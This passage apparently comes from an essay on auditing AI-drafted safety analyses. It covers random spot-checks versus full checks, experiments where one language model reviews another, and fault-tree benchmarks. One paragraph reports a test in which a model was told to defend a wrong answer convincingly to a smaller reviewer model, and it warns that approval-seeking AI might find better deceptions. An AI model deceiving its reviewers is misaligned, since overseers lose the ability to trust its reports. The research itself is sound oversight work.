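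The paper also compares several small checks with one large check that takes the same total effort. The task is to check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). The reviewer can either redo the full multiplication or run quick random tests, each of which a wrong product passes at most half the time. In the example, a wrong product may pass at most 5% of the time (δ), and a correct one may be rejected at most 10% of the time (γ). A correct full multiplication would expose any error, but the reviewer does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could pass 6.2% of the time. With five random tests, a wrong product passes at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one passes at least 91.1% of the time, so only the five tests meet both limits.

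The result depends on how hard each check is for the person, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. If the full multiplication is half as hard as they assumed, it also meets both limits. Small checks are better only if they are easier by enough to make up for the person having less effort to spend on each one and more chances to make a mistake. A more expert reviewer may be able to do the large check reliably without splitting it up.

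To apply this method to the pump, the auditor would need a claim that is definitely true or false, such as "every rate in the table is within the range that the records support". If the auditor chooses ranges that still justify the warranty when every rate is at its worst, small errors that all go in one direction are no longer a danger. The auditor can also follow up on suspicious answers, as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random. If only half are random, each passed check counts for about half as much. The guarantee holds however cleverly the AI answers, but it doesn't cover mistakes in the records or parts missing from the list.

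No human took part in the paper's simulations. One language model answered multiple-choice questions and defended its answers, and another acted as the reviewer. The reviewer did not use random checks or an evidence threshold, so the simulations did not test the guarantee, but they give some idea of how well one AI can review another. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. It accepted 67% of the initially correct answers without any change, and 15% of the wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was right. When Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed GPT-5.5's answers to the same harder questions, it accepted 73% of the correct ones and 37% of the wrong ones.

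In another test on the science questions, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet the correct answer but instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6% of cases. When they also told Sonnet that its reviewer was a smaller model and that its defence should be convincing, the rate rose to 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. These tests tried only two ways of deceiving the reviewer, and an AI trained to win approval might find more effective ones.

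### Fault trees that language models draft and use

Language models can now draft fault trees and work with existing ones. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 126 fault trees with an average of 140 nodes each. Experts wrote three by hand. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the rest from those examples, and experts reviewed the drafts for logical errors.

The benchmark tests whether a model can use a tree to diagnose a breakdown. The model receives the tree and questions a simulated user, who gives vague answers and corrects an earlier statement partway through. To pass, the model has to find every underlying fault within a limited number of turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, passing 53.76% of cases, and the best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, passed 41.40%. Wang and colleagues blame most failures on poor planning. Newer systems may do better, and diagnosing a fault differs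 from reviewing a tree for mistakes. Still, the tested models often failed even when given an expert-reviewed tree, so an auditor should not assume that an AI that presents a good tree will reason correctly from it.

One way around this problem is to let an ordinary program do the reasoning. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2026) uses a language model to turn technical documents into a logical model of a cooling system at a decommissioned nuclear reactor. Fixed rules then trace how a failure spreads through the logical model. At this stage, the language model only interprets the user's question and calls the right tool. The displayed model therefore produces the answer, as the first half of the sixth premise requires.

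Marandi and colleagues build their model from what the system has to do rather than from a list of failures. They argue that fault trees miss any failure that nobody anticipated, although two of them developed the alternative they recommend. For the pump, one function would be to keep water inside, and including it could reveal the missing line for corrosion. But the language model can still leave out a function or connect two parts wrongly, and they warn that such errors spread to the conclusions. They say experts need to validate the results.

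They also report that repeated runs produced consistent models of the cooling system. This is useful, but every run could leave out the same part. To measure how much a draft leaves out, an auditor needs a complete model to compare it with, and no such model exists for a new product. The pump's manufacturer could first ask the AI to model an older pump from its original design documents, then count how many of the causes of failure in that pump's repair records the AI had missed.
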